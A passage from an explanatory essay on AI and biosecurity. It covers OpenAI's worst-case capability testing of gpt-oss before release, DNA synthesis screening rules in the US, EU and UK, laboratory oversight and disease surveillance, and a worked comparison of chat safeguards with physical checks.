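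OpenAI first asked how capable the altered copy was in absolute terms. It did worse on nearly all of OpenAI's own biology tests than o3, which OpenAI had already judged to be below its High threshold. It was also worse than human experts at finding errors in protocols.

The second question was how much it would add to what people could already download. On SecureBio's tests, it scored about three to five points higher than a leading open-weight model with web browsing. On most of OpenAI's own tests, another open-weight model already did about as well as the ordinary version of gpt-oss. OpenAI concluded that the release might add slightly to the biological abilities available to the public, and this contributed to its decision to release the model.

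The comparison probably overstated how much gpt-oss would add, because OpenAI gave gpt-oss extra training but did not do the same for the other models. It was less cautious in assuming that nobody would later find a better way to improve gpt-oss. OpenAI can repeat its tests with newer methods, but it can't withdraw the model if the results are worse.

Judging each release by what it adds has the same weakness as a moving baseline in an uplift trial. If five developers each release a model that scores four points higher than the last, the total rise is 20 points. An absolute limit prevents this, which is why the comparison with the High threshold was the more important half of OpenAI's case. Casper and colleagues also recommend releasing models in stages, so that developers can see how people use a model while they can still reverse their decision to release it.

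### Checks outside the model

An attacker who gets good advice from a model still has to do physical work. According to NTI, the gap between what AI can do on a computer and what it can do in a laboratory is a significant constraint. Checks on physical work apply whether the advice came from an open model, a closed model or a textbook.

Many biologists order synthetic DNA from companies that make it to specification. In synthesis screening, the company compares each order with the genetic sequences of dangerous organisms and toxins. It also checks who the customer is, using a name, an address and usually an institution. If something looks concerning, staff can ask what the work is for and refuse the order.

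The rules on screening differ from country to country:

- **United States.** A federal framework published in 2024 told institutions with federal research funding to buy from suppliers that screen. In May 2025, a presidential order called for officials to revise or replace it. Senators Tom Cotton and Amy Klobuchar introduced the Biosecurity Modernization and Innovation Act in February 2026, which NTI described that spring as the most significant recent policy development.
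- **European Union.** In December 2025, the European Commission proposed binding rules as part of a Biotech Act. A proposal becomes law only if the European Parliament and the member states agree to it.
- **United Kingdom.** The government published screening guidance in October 2024. The guidance is voluntary.

These were the positions on the dates given, and governments may have changed them since.

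Laboratory biosafety oversight covers the people who work with dangerous organisms. Containment levels range from 1 for the least hazardous work to 4 for the most dangerous pathogens, and higher levels require more training, equipment and inspection. Committees review proposed experiments, and colleagues can see what someone is doing. This oversight is especially useful against skilled insiders, who are hard for chat safeguards to recognise.

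Disease surveillance and countermeasures limit the damage if prevention fails. Doctors, laboratories and wastewater tests can reveal an unusual outbreak. If cases double every five days, finding the outbreak 15 days earlier means finding it at an eighth of the size. Vaccines, treatments and protective equipment can then slow it. If each case would otherwise infect two people, and these measures prevent 60 per cent of those infections, each case infects an average of 0.8 people and the outbreak eventually dies out. These measures work equally well against natural epidemics, so they are worth having even if no one attempts an attack.

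### Do physical checks matter more than chat safeguards?

SecureBio argues that even the best safeguards on closed models offer little practical security if capable, permissive open models are freely available. Pačesa's comparison with uranium supports a similar conclusion, since knowledge is of little use without the materials. On this view, governments should put most of their effort into physical checks.

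An invented example shows how much depends on which models people use. Suppose 100 people want help with an attack, and half of them turn to hosted models. Safeguards on those models stop 80 per cent of that half, and physical checks stop 90 per cent of everyone who remains:

| Protection | Half use open models | Nine in ten use open models |
|---|---|---|
| None | 100 | 100 |
| Chat safeguards only | 60 | 92 |
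| Physical checks only | 10 | 10 |
| Both | 6 | 9.2 |

Physical checks account for most of the reduction in both cases. Chat safeguards cut the remaining number by 40 per cent when half the people use hosted models, but by only 8 per cent when nine in ten use open ones. The example assumes that the two protections work independently and that physical checks are very effective. If physical checks stopped only half of attempts, 30 people would still get through both protections in the first case, and chat safeguards would prevent a larger number of people from getting through.

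Some evidence also suggests that materials aren't the only barrier. The Active Site trial gave every participant a laboratory and supplies, but very few finished the core tasks. If a lack of skill and good advice stops many people, safeguards that withhold advice help keep that barrier in place. They also act before anyone has ordered materials.

The case for having both model safeguards and defenses outside the model is therefore stronger than the case for choosing one. A developer's safeguard on a closed model protects against a new ability only until open models catch up, which may take four months or perhaps eight. Physical checks and disease surveillance don't expire in this way, but they can take years to build, so governments would have to start on them well before an open model reaches a dangerous level.
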